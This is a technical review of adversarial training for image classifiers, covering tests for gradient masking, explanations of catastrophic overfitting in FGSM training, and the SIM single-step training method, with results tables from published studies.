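The Inception ResNet v2 ensemble came first among 70 defences in the opening round of a 2017 competition, where attackers had no access to the networks. It scored 95.3% on a deliberately easy set of images. Tramèr and colleagues then published the network, and many later entries built on it. The eventual winner also averaged 95.3% but fell to 11.8% against some attacks. The best worst-case result, 53.6%, came from a team that randomly altered images before feeding them to the published network. None of these attackers could query the defences, but Tramèr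 and colleagues note that an attacker who could see a network's confidence scores could estimate its gradients and then use R+FGSM.

### Tests for gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients. Each is a result that should not occur if the attack is working properly.

| Sign | Why it should not occur | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| A single-step attack beats a multi-step attack | A multi-step attack can correct its direction | The multi-step attack is probably stuck at a local peak |
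| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can | Gradients that hide adversarial examples |
| An attack with an unlimited budget leaves some images correctly classified | With no limit, an attacker can replace the whole image | A search that fails even where success is certain |
| Random sampling, with 100,000 or more points, finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed | Gradients should guide the search better than chance | Gradients that are no help in the search |
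| A larger budget does not make the attack more successful | The larger budget includes every smaller perturbation | Gradients that mislead over longer distances |

The first and third signs may not appear even when FGSM training causes masking. In Gomes's tests, the network trained with ε = 16/255 had 88.5% accuracy under FGSM at that budget and 0% under PGD, so the multi-step attack was stronger, as expected without masking. PGD with an unlimited budget also reduced accuracy to 0%. The second and fifth signs do appear if FGSM is the white-box attack. SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs, reduced accuracy to 1%, and raising the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 increased accuracy under FGSM from 77.0% to 88.5%. The simplest test for such a network is PGD, which gets past the curvature near the image and shows that the network is not robust.

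The other signs matter more when PGD fails too. A defence called Adversarial Interpolation had 73.5% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 but 39.0% under AutoAttack. PGD with an unlimited budget still left 4% of images correctly classified, so the problem could be detected without a stronger attack.

Gomes proposes a large gap between single-step and stronger attacks as another sign of masking, and also measures the cosine similarity between FGSM and PGD perturbations. At ε = 8/255, the similarity was 0.72 for the PGD-trained network, 0.70 for the robust FGSM run and 0.07 for the masked one, but it was also 0.06 for an ordinary ResNet-18. A low similarity shows only that FGSM gives a poor attack direction, which is normal for an undefended network. It suggests masking when accuracy under FGSM is also high.

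*Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) reports a CIFAR-10 defence that passes the checks for gradient masking. Its accuracy was 76.81% under PGD-1 and 44.83% under PGD-40. Accuracy was 70.13% under perturbations transferred from another network, so the white-box attack was much stronger. With no limit on perturbation size, accuracy fell to 0%. Testing 100,000 random samples around each image that was still classified correctly under PGD found no adversarial examples. As ε rose from 8/255 to 64/255, accuracy under PGD-40 fell steadily to 8.12%.

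*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises against relying on FGSM alone or on the attack used in training. It recommends comparing attacks image by image, because an average can hide images on which only a gradient-free attack succeeds. It also recommends doubling the number of steps to check that an attack has converged.

In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues automate six such checks. One detects gradients that are exactly zero, and another detects a loss that changes by 10% or more on average when the input moves randomly by up to 0.001. A third detects attacks that pass through an adversarial example but return a later point that fails. The PGD code in four widely used libraries had this fault, which makes any network look more robust than it is. Pintor and colleagues compare their checks to software testing,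 which can find known bugs but cannot prove that there are none. Carlini and colleagues likewise warn that completely ineffective defences could pass everything on their list.

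## Why can robustness collapse in the middle of training?

Gradient masking can begin suddenly. A network trained with FGSM may gain real robustness to multi-step attacks over many epochs, then lose all of it within one epoch while becoming more robust to FGSM. Wong and colleagues reported this in 2020 and called it catastrophic overfitting. Researchers have since attributed it to the shape of the loss around each image, patterns in the perturbations that reveal the label, and drift in the network's weights.

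### What a collapse looks like

Wong and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 and tested them with 50 PGD steps and ten restarts. In the table, early stopping means ending training once accuracy under PGD drops on a small batch of training images.

| Training attack | Early stopping | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step of 8/255 from the clean image | No | 85.18% | 0.00% |
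| Step of 8/255 from the clean image | Yes | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Step of 16/255 from a random start | No | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Step of 16/255 from a random start | Yes | 70.93% | 40.38% |
| Step of 10/255 from a random start | No | 83.81% | 46.06% |

Stopping training early preserves much of the robustness but lowers clean accuracy by 14 to 15 points. Wong and colleagues found that the learning-rate schedule and the number of epochs also affect whether robustness collapses.

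Here the network overfits to one attack rather than to particular images, so its accuracy under PGD falls to zero even on the training images. Robust overfitting is a different problem, in which robust accuracy on test images declines gradually over a long training run.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked one FGSM training run on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23, accuracy against PGD attacks fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy against FGSM attacks rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% higher than under FGSM, so FGSM's single step had been solving the inner maximisation almost as well as PGD.

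*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) counts a run as collapsed if its PGD-10 accuracy drops by more than 30 points in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three, while its FGSM accuracy stays above 30%.

Collapse is more common with single-step attacks but not limited to them. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also saw it in Free adversarial training and in PGD-2 training, at larger budgets than for plain FGSM. All the methods they compared did about equally well up to ε = 6/255 on CIFAR-10 and up to 4/255 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

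Wong and colleagues suggested that FGSM training fails because its examples are too uniform. Apart from clipping, FGSM moves every pixel by exactly ε, so the network trains only at the corners of the permitted region. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD-10 and moving each perturbation to a corner before training on it. The network reached 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 training, so training only at corners is harmless if the corners are well chosen.

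### Lost local linearity

FGSM picks the best corner if the gradient stays the same throughout the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how nearly this holds with gradient alignment:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D,\;\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big],\qquad \eta \text{ uniform in } [-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^d$$

The cosine compares the direction of the gradient at the clean image with its direction at a random point within the budget. Alignment is 1 if the loss is linear throughout the budget.

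In the run that collapsed around epoch 23, gradient alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, and the cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD perturbations fell with it. Before training, alignment was 0.85. For a network with a single convolutional layer and random weights, Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that alignment is at least 0.5 if the network has enough filters and the image has enough patches. This high initial alignment helps explain why FGSM training works at first.

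Andriushchenko and Flammarion also made robustness collapse in a network small enough to inspect, with one convolutional layer of four filters. A filter is a small grid of weights (here 3 × 3 per colour channel) that the network applies at every position in the image. With ε = 10/255, accuracy under PGD and gradient alignment both fell around epoch 6. One filter had become a version of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that strongly amplifies pixel-level noise. When they set this filter to zero, alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, its value before the collapse.

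The Laplace filter ruins gradient alignment because ReLU units contribute to the gradient only where their input is positive. On a clean image, the filter's output was mostly negative, so most of its units were off. A little random noise switched nearly half of them on. Suppose the filter covers 100 positions of equal importance, with one unit on for the clean image and 50 on after the noise. Even if the original unit stays on, the cosine between the clean and noisy gradients is 1/√(1 × 50), or about 0.14.

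Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find any such filter in deep networks, so the way the small network loses linearity may not be the usual way. In the deep network, alignment and robustness fell in the same epoch, so the timing doesn't show whether misalignment caused the collapse. They prevented the collapse by adding the GradAlign penalty on misaligned gradients, which is better evidence that misalignment contributes to it.

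But other interventions work without acting on the gradients directly. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) simplified GradAlign. Aligning the network's scores instead of its gradients halved the training time and gave better results, and adding noise to the images prevented the collapse without any alignment term. A remedy's success is therefore weak evidence for the theory that inspired it. The linearity explanation could still be right, since training on noisy images could also keep the gradients aligned.

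The ImageNet results are harder to explain. At ε = 2/255 and 4/255, plain FGSM training did not collapse, and alignment declined gradually, as it does in PGD training. At 6/255, a run with random starts collapsed after three epochs, but plain FGSM did not. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, random starts had delayed the collapse to larger values of ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the compute to repeat the ImageNet runs with other random seeds, so the reversal may be due to chance.

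### Distorted loss along the attack's path

Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-Step Adversarial Training*, look at the line between the clean image and the FGSM image. FGSM training uses only the far end of this line, so the network can learn to classify that point correctly while smaller steps in the same direction still fool it. Kim et al. call this decision boundary distortion.

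The earlier two-dimensional example has a mild form of this distortion, because the loss peaks about a quarter of the way along the line to the FGSM point. Training only at the FGSM point gives the network no information about that peak.

The corner experiment also limits this explanation. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion moved PGD examples to the corners, they too left out every smaller perturbation, but the network stayed robust. Training only on the largest perturbations therefore cannot be enough to cause a collapse. The distortion probably needs an attack that, unlike PGD, computes no gradients at the points between the original input and the corner.

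Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, links the start of a collapse to abnormal adversarial examples, which have a lower loss than the clean input. In Lin's experiments with FGSM from a random start at a budget of 16/255, the network collapsed in the ninth epoch. A few abnormal examples already existed before then, when the decision boundary was only slightly distorted.

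Lin describes a feedback loop. Training on an abnormal example lowers the loss at a point where the attack has already failed. This bends the decision boundary further, so the attack fails on more images and produces more abnormal examples. A regulariser that suppresses abnormal examples prevented the collapse.

Abnormal examples are by definition failed attacks, and failed attacks also define catastrophic overfitting, so their number is expected to rise during the collapse. The evidence that matters is their presence before it. This does not explain what starts the loop, since a few abnormal examples evidently do not cause an immediate collapse.

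### Perturbations as backdoor triggers

In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds a small pattern, called the trigger, to some of the training images and labels them with a chosen class. The trained network then predicts that class whenever an image contains the trigger and classifies other images normally. A related method makes data "unlearnable" by adding patterns to all the images without changing the labels, so that a network trained on them learns the patterns instead of the content.

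Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* that catastrophic overfitting is a weak form of backdoor. In their account, FGSM perturbations contain a pattern specific to each class, and the network learns a separate pathway that predicts the label from that pattern. This resembles the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues found in 2016.

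To test the idea, Zhao and colleagues kept a running average of the perturbation signs for each class and added a term to the training loss that is lower when each perturbation differs from its class average. They tried this with two networks, two data sets (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and two versions of FGSM, one with random starts and one with starts built from earlier perturbations. The term prevented the collapse that otherwise occurred in all eight combinations. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with random starts and perturbations of up to 16/255, it raised final accuracy under PGD-50 from 0% to 21.0%.

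Zhao and colleagues take this as confirmation that class patterns exist, but several very different penalties also prevent collapse. The formula alone does not explain how the term changes the weights, because the term depends on them only through the signs of gradients, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere.

Two of the paper's other results fit this explanation poorly. Perturbations from a stable network formed separate groups for each class, while those from a collapsed network overlapped completely. If the collapsed network were identifying the class from the perturbation, one would expect its perturbations to be the ones that form separate groups. Zhao and colleagues respond that the trigger is only a small part of each perturbation.

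The accuracies on test images are also hard to reconcile with a trigger. A pattern that reveals the label should make attacked images easier to classify than clean ones. Zhao and colleagues report that accuracy on the training images was higher under attack than on clean images, or about equal. But on test images, accuracy under FGSM was higher than clean accuracy for only one of the eight collapsed networks. The test attack may have differed from the training attack, which could have weakened any trigger.

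The backdoor comparison also led Zhao and colleagues to examine the weights, and they found that collapsed networks contained outliers, which are weights much larger than the average in their layer. Penalising these outliers during training kept all three runs stable for both versions of FGSM. An ordinary penalty on large weights failed, and clipping the outliers helped only some of the time.

The same penalty partly worked on unlearnable data. With class patterns of size 4/255, it raised clean accuracy from 17.5% to 86.7%, about as high as adversarial training. With patterns of size 8/255, accuracy reached only 46.6%, compared with 86.3% for adversarial training. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a network can link a strong pattern to a label without any unusual weights. The experiment supports some shared mechanism when the patterns are weak, but it doesn't show that FGSM perturbations contain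 such patterns.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that its measure of cross-class features dropped sharply after a collapse, and robust accuracy fell to nearly zero. Cross-class features help to recognise several classes, as wheels do for cars and trucks. Forgetting them would make sense if the network had found a shortcut for each class, but any other cause of the collapse could equally have led to this forgetting. The paper reports the same forgetting in robust overfitting, so the forgetting cannot by itself explain why a collapse is so sudden.

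### Weights that drift while the training loss stays flat

Measurements taken once per epoch can miss most of a collapse. Pan therefore trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255 and saved two versions of the network every 100 batches, or about four times per epoch. One version had the current weights, w. The other had their exponential moving average, which changes slightly after every batch:

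$$\bar w \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar w + 0.0005\,w$$

The average mostly reflects the last few thousand batches. Before testing an averaged network, Pan recomputed the statistics in its normalisation layers from 4,096 training images. Without this correction, the averaged network did no better than guessing.

The network collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs. The table compares two checkpoints from one run, 100 batches apart.

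| Measurement | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between the training-attack and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The training attack had stopped working, so the network was in effect training on clean images, and its clean accuracy rose. When Pan repeated the run with checkpoints every 25 batches, the sharp drop in robustness took only 75 batches.

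The averaged network kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD-10 throughout, and its cosine stayed between 0.75 and 0.83. This is partly because 100 batches after a collapse, only about 5% of the average comes from collapsed weights. Longer runs are more informative. Pan examined published training curves for 11 CIFAR-10 runs that had collapsed. In four, the averaged network collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later, and in the other seven it did not collapse within 100 epochs. On CIFAR-100, the averaged network collapsed after 1 to 29 epochs in all nine runs where the curves showed whether it did.

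### The path from robust to collapsed weights

Pan next measured what lies between the two versions of the network, by moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones:

$$w(\alpha) = \bar w + \alpha\,(w-\bar w),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

He did this for 12 pairs of checkpoints, six from before the collapse and six from after it, and computed a new training attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every path. On the paths to collapsed weights, accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value, mostly beyond α = 0.6. The training loss was no lower at the collapsed end than at the start.

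Pan concludes from this that the network collapses because its weights drift, not because it finds a better solution. The drift is in a direction that barely affects the training loss, so training does not push the weights back. Random movements in such a direction would accumulate in the current weights but mostly cancel in the averaged weights.

"Flat" may be too strong a word for the training loss. Pan trained with smoothed labels, which put about 60% of the target probability on the true class and spread the rest over the others. With ten classes, the lowest possible loss is then about 1.5, and a network that gives every class equal probability has a loss of 2.3. If the measured loss used these labels, a 7.5% change could be about a sixth of the range between these two values. Accuracy under FGSM also rises during a collapse, which suggests that the collapse may benefit the training objective.

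The collapse was less sudden than it looks from the drop in accuracy. The cosine between the training attack and PGD fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness dropped. None of the once-per-epoch measurements that Pan tried gave a reliable warning. Testing with a weak multi-step attack was misleading, because accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while PGD-10 defeated the network.

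Images also became vulnerable at different times. Of the validation images that the network had classified correctly under attack, 16% became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. These were mostly images on which the true class had only a small lead over the next-highest class (a median of 1.02, compared with 1.62 for the rest). Images became vulnerable in a similar order in a second, independently trained network, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

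### Resetting to the averaged weights

If the average is still robust when the current weights collapse, replacing the current weights with the average should undo the damage. Pan's method measures accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images after each epoch. If this accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far, the method resets the weights to their average and continues training. It waits at least three epochs between resets and makes at most five resets. Pan chose 8 points because accuracy never dropped by more than 6.5 points in healthy runs, but dropped by at least 9.6 in the first bad epoch of each collapse.

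The reset does not fix plain FGSM training. Accuracy under AutoAttack ended at 38.3%, about the same as keeping the averaged weights from an ordinary FGSM run. Without the limits on resets, the program made 68 in 100 epochs. Pan attributes this to the drift in plain FGSM training having a consistent direction, so that it does not cancel out and eventually moves the average too. This explanation weakens the claim that the weights merely wander, at least for plain FGSM, where he measured the flat path.

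For his main results, Pan therefore used a different single-step method, whose loss also penalises differences between the network's scores on clean and attacked images. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without the reset and none of four collapsed with it. But the reset fired in only one of the four guarded runs. Another seed that had collapsed without the reset never triggered it in the guarded run, so the reset cannot explain why that run did not collapse. Pan notes that even adding measurements to the code can change which seeds collapse. With only four runs, a true collapse rate as high as 53% would still be consistent with seeing no collapses.

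The best evidence that the reset works comes from repeating training with the one seed that needed it. With a threshold of 8 points, the run recovered and ended with 50.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10, the reset came one epoch later, and the run ended at 7.9%. Resetting at epoch 18 without any detector gave 50.0%, so the averaged weights caused the recovery and the detector only provided the timing.

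The detector misses some collapses. In one run, accuracy under PGD-10 on the held-out images stayed at 59%, while accuracy under PGD-50 on the test images fell to 25.6%. The study is a preprint by a single author, and its detailed measurements of the collapse come from a few runs of one network on CIFAR-10. Its account of drift is a promising hypothesis that other groups need to test.

Other studies have also found that a collapsed network can recover quickly. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), plain FGSM training continued successfully after each collapse when a few batches of PGD were used. The paper concludes that successful FGSM training depends on the ability to recover, and that random starts help by making recovery more likely. Zhao and colleagues found that one epoch of training on clean images also restored stability, although they warn that the collapse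 tends to return. The recovery after a few PGD batches is consistent with Pan's explanation, because PGD finds adversarial examples that FGSM misses and so includes them in the training loss.

### Which explanations fit together

The explanations based on the shape of the loss are compatible, and one of them partly implies the others. As plain FGSM moves away from the clean image, the loss at first rises at a rate set by the size of the gradient. If the loss ends lower than it started, it must have peaked in between. Every abnormal example from plain FGSM therefore has a distorted path, along which the gradient must have changed direction. A distorted path does not always produce an abnormal example, because the loss can peak partway and still end higher than it started.

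Weight drift is compatible with all of these explanations, since it describes how the weights change, while the others describe how that change affects the loss around each image. Pan's cosine between attack directions closely tracks gradient alignment in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, so both studies probably observed the same loss of linearity.

Researchers disagree more about where in the network the damage lies. A single filter was responsible in the four-filter network, and Zhao and colleagues point to outlier weights. Lin also attributes collapse to "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which let the network resist the training attack without becoming robust, and he disrupts them by perturbing the weights during training. Pan found the damage spread more widely. He took the blocks of weights that had changed most and restored their values from before the collapse, but accuracy under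 PGD-10 rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% originally. The results are not directly comparable, because Zhao and colleagues used twice the budget and their outliers are individual weights, not whole blocks. Restoring only the outliers in one of Pan's collapsed networks would test whether they cause the damage.

The backdoor explanation holds that the perturbation signals the label to the network, whereas the loss-shape explanations require only that the perturbation has become harmless. Swapping perturbations between images would distinguish the two. A researcher could compute the FGSM perturbation for a picture of a cat on a collapsed network and add it to a picture of a truck. The network should often answer "cat" if the perturbation works as a trigger, but still answer "truck" if it is merely harmless. Repeating the swap on a checkpoint from before the collapse would give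 a baseline for how often such a perturbation changes the answer.

A positive result would not show whether the trigger caused the collapse or developed afterwards. To find out, the researcher could repeat the swap every 25 batches through a collapse while recording gradient alignment, the number of abnormal examples and the size of the outlier weights. Anything that changes only after robustness is lost cannot have started the collapse.

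## How does SIM spread a multi-step attack over training epochs?

SIM, the Single-Step Epoch-Iterative Method, runs a multi-step attack one step per training epoch. In each epoch it computes one attack gradient per image, as FGSM training does, but starts from the perturbed image saved in the previous epoch. After ten epochs, each image has received ten attack steps, and the network has trained on the image after each step. The workshop paper *Using Intuition from Empirical Properties to Simplify Adversarial Training Defense* (Liu, Khalil and Khreishah, 2019) proposed the idea. *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Khalil and Khreishah, 2020) named it and tested it on CIFAR-10.

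*Adversarial Training Methods for Deep Learning* (Zhao, Alwidian and Mahmoud, 2022) lists SIM with FGSM and eFGSM as a single-step white-box attack. But SIM is a way of scheduling an attack during training, because its steps against a network with fixed weights would be the same as BIM's. The abbreviation also stands for the scale-invariant method, an unrelated attack that makes adversarial examples transfer better between networks.

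### The two experiments behind the method

Liu and colleagues write BIM(n₁, n₂) for a BIM attack that takes n₂ steps of size ε/n₁. They attacked one ordinary and one BIM-trained network on each of three data sets, with budgets of 0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.2 for Fashion-MNIST (small grayscale images of clothing).

In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues set n₁ equal to n₂ and raised both to 30. Each step became smaller as the number of steps grew, so the total was always ε. On all six networks, the error rate levelled off at about five steps. They conclude that training with around five steps is as effective as training with 30.

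The experiment supports this only indirectly, because it measured attacks on already trained networks. In other experiments, training with more steps sometimes helped. In the 2019 workshop paper, training with 30 steps instead of 10 made almost no difference on MNIST but raised accuracy under 30-step BIM from 66.0% to 70.8% on Fashion-MNIST. In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Zheng and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with 3, 5 and 10 steps and measured 41.4%, 43.6% and 47.1% accuracy under PGD-20.

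Setting n₁ equal to n₂ also limits a pixel's total movement to ε, so it cannot fully recover from steps in the wrong direction. One MNIST network in the 2020 preprint kept 74.0% accuracy under 30 steps of ε/30, but what appears to be the same network (its FGSM accuracy was identical in both experiments) kept only 42.3% under 40 steps of ε/10. An attack that has levelled off in the first experiment can therefore still be far from the inner maximum.

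The second experiment measured error rates on BIM's intermediate images. The attack took 30 steps. The minimum number of steps needed to move a pixel by the full ε, n₁, was 10 on the two greyscale data sets and 7 on CIFAR-10. Against ordinary networks, the images were nearly as damaging after five steps as after 30. Against BIM-trained networks, the error rate rose steeply for about n₁ steps, reaching about 80% of its final value (90% on CIFAR-10), and then rose slowly.

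These percentages include images that the network misclassifies without any attack, which make up about a third of the final errors for a BIM-trained CIFAR-10 network. Even so, the intermediate images cause many additional errors. BIM training updates the weights only on the last image, while SIM uses every image.

### One attack step per epoch

SIM stores a perturbation δ for every training image and works in cycles of n₂ epochs:

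1. At the start of a cycle, set δ to zero for every image.
2. In each epoch, compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ with the current weights.
3. Move every entry of δ by ε/n₁ in the direction of the gradient's sign, then clip δ to the budget and the image to the valid range.
4. Train on the clean and the perturbed image, and keep δ for the next epoch.
5. After n₂ epochs, start a new cycle.

With θ_t for the weights when the image comes up in epoch t, the update is

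$$\delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta_t + \frac{\varepsilon}{n_1}\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta_t,\, x+\delta_t,\, y)\big)\Big)$$

SIM works like BIM, except that the weights change between steps. Free adversarial training also carries perturbations forward, but it replays batches, which risks forgetting. SIM avoids that risk because it doesn't change the order of the training data.

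The formula in the 2020 preprint clips each new step to between −ε and ε, whereas the one above clips the total. The preprint's clip has no effect because a step of ε/n₁ is never larger than ε. As printed, the formula could let 20 steps of ε/10 move an MNIST pixel by 0.6, twice the limit of 0.3.

Liu and colleagues almost certainly meant to limit the total perturbation. They define adversarial examples as staying within an ℓ∞ budget and describe SIM's search region as growing until it fills that budget. Their BIM formula has the same flaw, but their BIM attacks gained strength much more slowly once the steps added up to ε, as expected if the total was limited.

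SIM(10,20) on MNIST takes steps of 0.03 and resets every 20 epochs. The table shows a pixel with an original value of 0.40 and a gradient that is always positive.

| Epoch | Perturbation | Pixel value used in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.03 | 0.43 |
| 2 | +0.06 | 0.46 |
| 5 | +0.15 | 0.55 |
| 9 | +0.27 | 0.67 |
| 10 | +0.30 | 0.70 |
| 11 to 20 | +0.30 | 0.70 |
| 21, after the reset | +0.03 | 0.43 |

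The pixel reaches the limit in epoch 10 and stays there until the reset if the gradient stays positive. If the gradient instead turns negative in epoch 13 and stays negative, the perturbation shrinks by 0.03 per epoch and is still +0.06 in epoch 20, so the pixel spends eight epochs on the wrong side of its original value. A BIM attack with the same step size would not have this lag because it would take all 20 steps against the current weights.

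### Do old perturbations still fool the network?

SIM depends on the network changing slowly enough that the previous epoch's perturbation is still useful. Zheng and colleagues tested this for ATTA, their later method based on the same idea. They trained a network with PGD-10 and saved its weights after each of the last few epochs. Adversarial examples made on any of the three previous versions kept at least 93% of their strength against the latest one, measured by both error rate and loss. Examples made on networks trained separately from different random seeds transferred less well.

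Perturbations also grew stronger as they were carried from one epoch to the next. With one step per epoch, they reached the same loss as a fresh PGD-12 attack after ten epochs on CIFAR-10, and matched PGD-35 after 40 epochs on MNIST. These measurements come from networks trained with a multi-step attack, so they don't show that perturbations stay as effective across epochs when the network trains on single steps from the start.

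The lag may have a benefit. FGSM training can fail because the network learns to distort its gradient at the clean image, which spoils the whole perturbation. In SIM(10,20), the current gradient controls only a tenth of the budget per epoch, and the rest of the perturbation comes from gradients computed with earlier weights. Ensemble adversarial training relies on a similar principle by taking perturbations from other networks. The protection is weaker in SIM because the earlier weights belong to the same network and could already have misleading gradients. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

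### Over-perturbation

If n₁ equals n₂, a pixel can reach the perturbation limit ε only in the last epoch of each cycle, so the network trains mostly on weak examples. Liu and colleagues found that networks trained with basic SIM resisted multi-step attacks less well than networks trained on the finished attack. They therefore make n₁ smaller than n₂, which they call over-perturbation. Despite the name, the total perturbation stays within ε, but the attack continues after it could first have reached that limit.

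SIM can then produce full-strength examples in n₂ − n₁ + 1 of every n₂ epochs. That is 1 epoch in 10 for SIM(10,10), 11 in 20 for SIM(10,20) and 9 in 10 for SIM(2,10), the setting used for CIFAR-10. Larger steps also shorten the lag. With SIM(2,10), a pixel can cross from one end of its permitted range to the other in four epochs.

Ordinary PGD training already uses over-perturbation, since the steps that Mądry and colleagues used add up to more than ε on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. To test whether this matters, Liu and colleagues trained networks with 30-step PGD and varied n₁ from 30 down to 10. On Fashion-MNIST, some networks trained without over-perturbation were much less robust. They suspect that the random start is the cause, because it can move a pixel the wrong way, which the attack must then undo. A pixel that starts at −ε and should end at +ε has to travel 2ε, and 30 steps of ε/30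 cover only half of that.

### Accuracy and training time

Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and tested it with BIM(4,20), which takes 20 steps of 2/255, starting from the clean image. ATDA, an earlier single-step method, adds terms to the training loss.

| Training | Clean | Under FGSM | Under BIM(4,20) | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.74% | 17.89% | 5.56% | – |
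| Free (m = 8) | 73.96% | 48.96% | 38.68% | 25,924 |
| ATDA | 89.11% | 65.77% | 8.02% | 33,012 |
| SIM(2,10) | 77.21% | 54.12% | 43.69% | 26,692 |
| BIM(4,7) | 80.83% | 56.32% | 46.77% | 111,373 |

Training with SIM took about a quarter as long as training with BIM, but accuracy was 3.1 points lower under attack and 3.6 points lower on clean images. Starting the test attack from a random point changed SIM's accuracy under attack by only 0.1 points.

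SIM's robustness looks real because its accuracy is only 10.4 points higher under FGSM than under BIM(4,20), close to the 9.6-point difference for the BIM-trained network. The difference for ATDA is 57.8 points, which is typical of a network that resists only the attack it trained on.

The tests on the two grey data sets used BIM(10,40), which takes 40 steps of ε/10.

| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, attacked |
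|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.84% | 0.94% | 91.64% | 5.96% |
| Free (m = 10) | 98.72% | 1.56% | 89.45% | 7.39% |
| ATDA | 97.55% | 42.34% | 84.64% | 25.81% |
| SIM(10,20) | 99.00% | 92.55% | 88.96% | 65.93% |
| BIM(10,30) | 99.01% | 93.83% | 86.19% | 69.71% |

SIM comes within 1.3 points of BIM training on MNIST and 3.8 on Fashion-MNIST, where it is more accurate on clean images. Free training fails on both, although its MNIST network was 95.94% accurate under FGSM. Liu and colleagues attribute this failure to Free's full-size steps, which leave each pixel only a few possible positions, mostly at the edge of the budget. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Free works on CIFAR-10 with the same full-size steps. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also found that training only at well-chosen corners of the budget does no harm.

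In the preprint, SIM took 293 seconds to train on MNIST and BIM took 867, about three times as long. In the earlier 2019 workshop paper, an epoch with these small networks took 17.1 seconds with FGSM, 18.7 with SIM, 56.5 with 10-step BIM and 142.4 with 30-step BIM. Carrying perturbations over therefore added about 9% to FGSM's training time. The preprint's threefold saving matches the workshop timings for a 10-step attack. For 30 steps, those timings would give a 7.6-fold saving.

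### How strong is the evidence for SIM?

Liu and colleagues left out the most important comparison, FGSM training with a random start, on the grounds that earlier studies had shown it to fail. Wong and colleagues got it to work on CIFAR-10 in the same year, with higher clean accuracy than SIM and 46% robust accuracy under a stronger attack than BIM(4,20). They needed about six minutes to reach 45%, while SIM took 26,692 seconds (7.4 hours). The networks, GPUs and training schedules differed, so the single step explains little of this difference in time. But SIM's advantage over Free and ATDA doesn't establish that it was the best single-step method available.

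Liu and colleagues report that they fine-tuned every competing method, but their Free network had only 73.96% clean accuracy. Zheng and colleagues measured 85.54% for Free with a larger network. For SIM, Liu and colleagues tried several combinations of n₁ and n₂ and reported the best, which may slightly overstate the method's performance.

Liu, Khalil and Khreishah tested robustness only with FGSM, BIM and PGD. AutoAttack would probably lower the figures for both SIM and BIM training, but how much it would change the gap between them is unknown. The largest images in the preprint are 32 × 32 pixels. In the 2021 conference version, they added experiments on ImageNet and report that SIM scales to it and outperforms earlier single-step methods.

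### ATDA and its re-test

ATDA, short for Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation, was the leading single-step method when SIM appeared. Song, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation*, treat clean and adversarial images as two related kinds of data, and train the network to give them similar scores. They generate the attacked images with FGSM, using the class the network predicts in order to avoid label leaking. The loss is

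$$L = L_{\text{clean}} + L_{\text{FGSM}} + \lambda\,(L_{\text{mean}} + L_{\text{cov}} + L_{\text{margin}}),\qquad \lambda = \tfrac13$$

The first two terms are ordinary classification losses. L_mean is the distance between the average score vectors of the clean and attacked images, and L_cov is the distance between their covariance matrices, which describe how the class scores vary together. L_margin pulls each image's scores towards a running average for its class and pushes them away from the averages of other classes.

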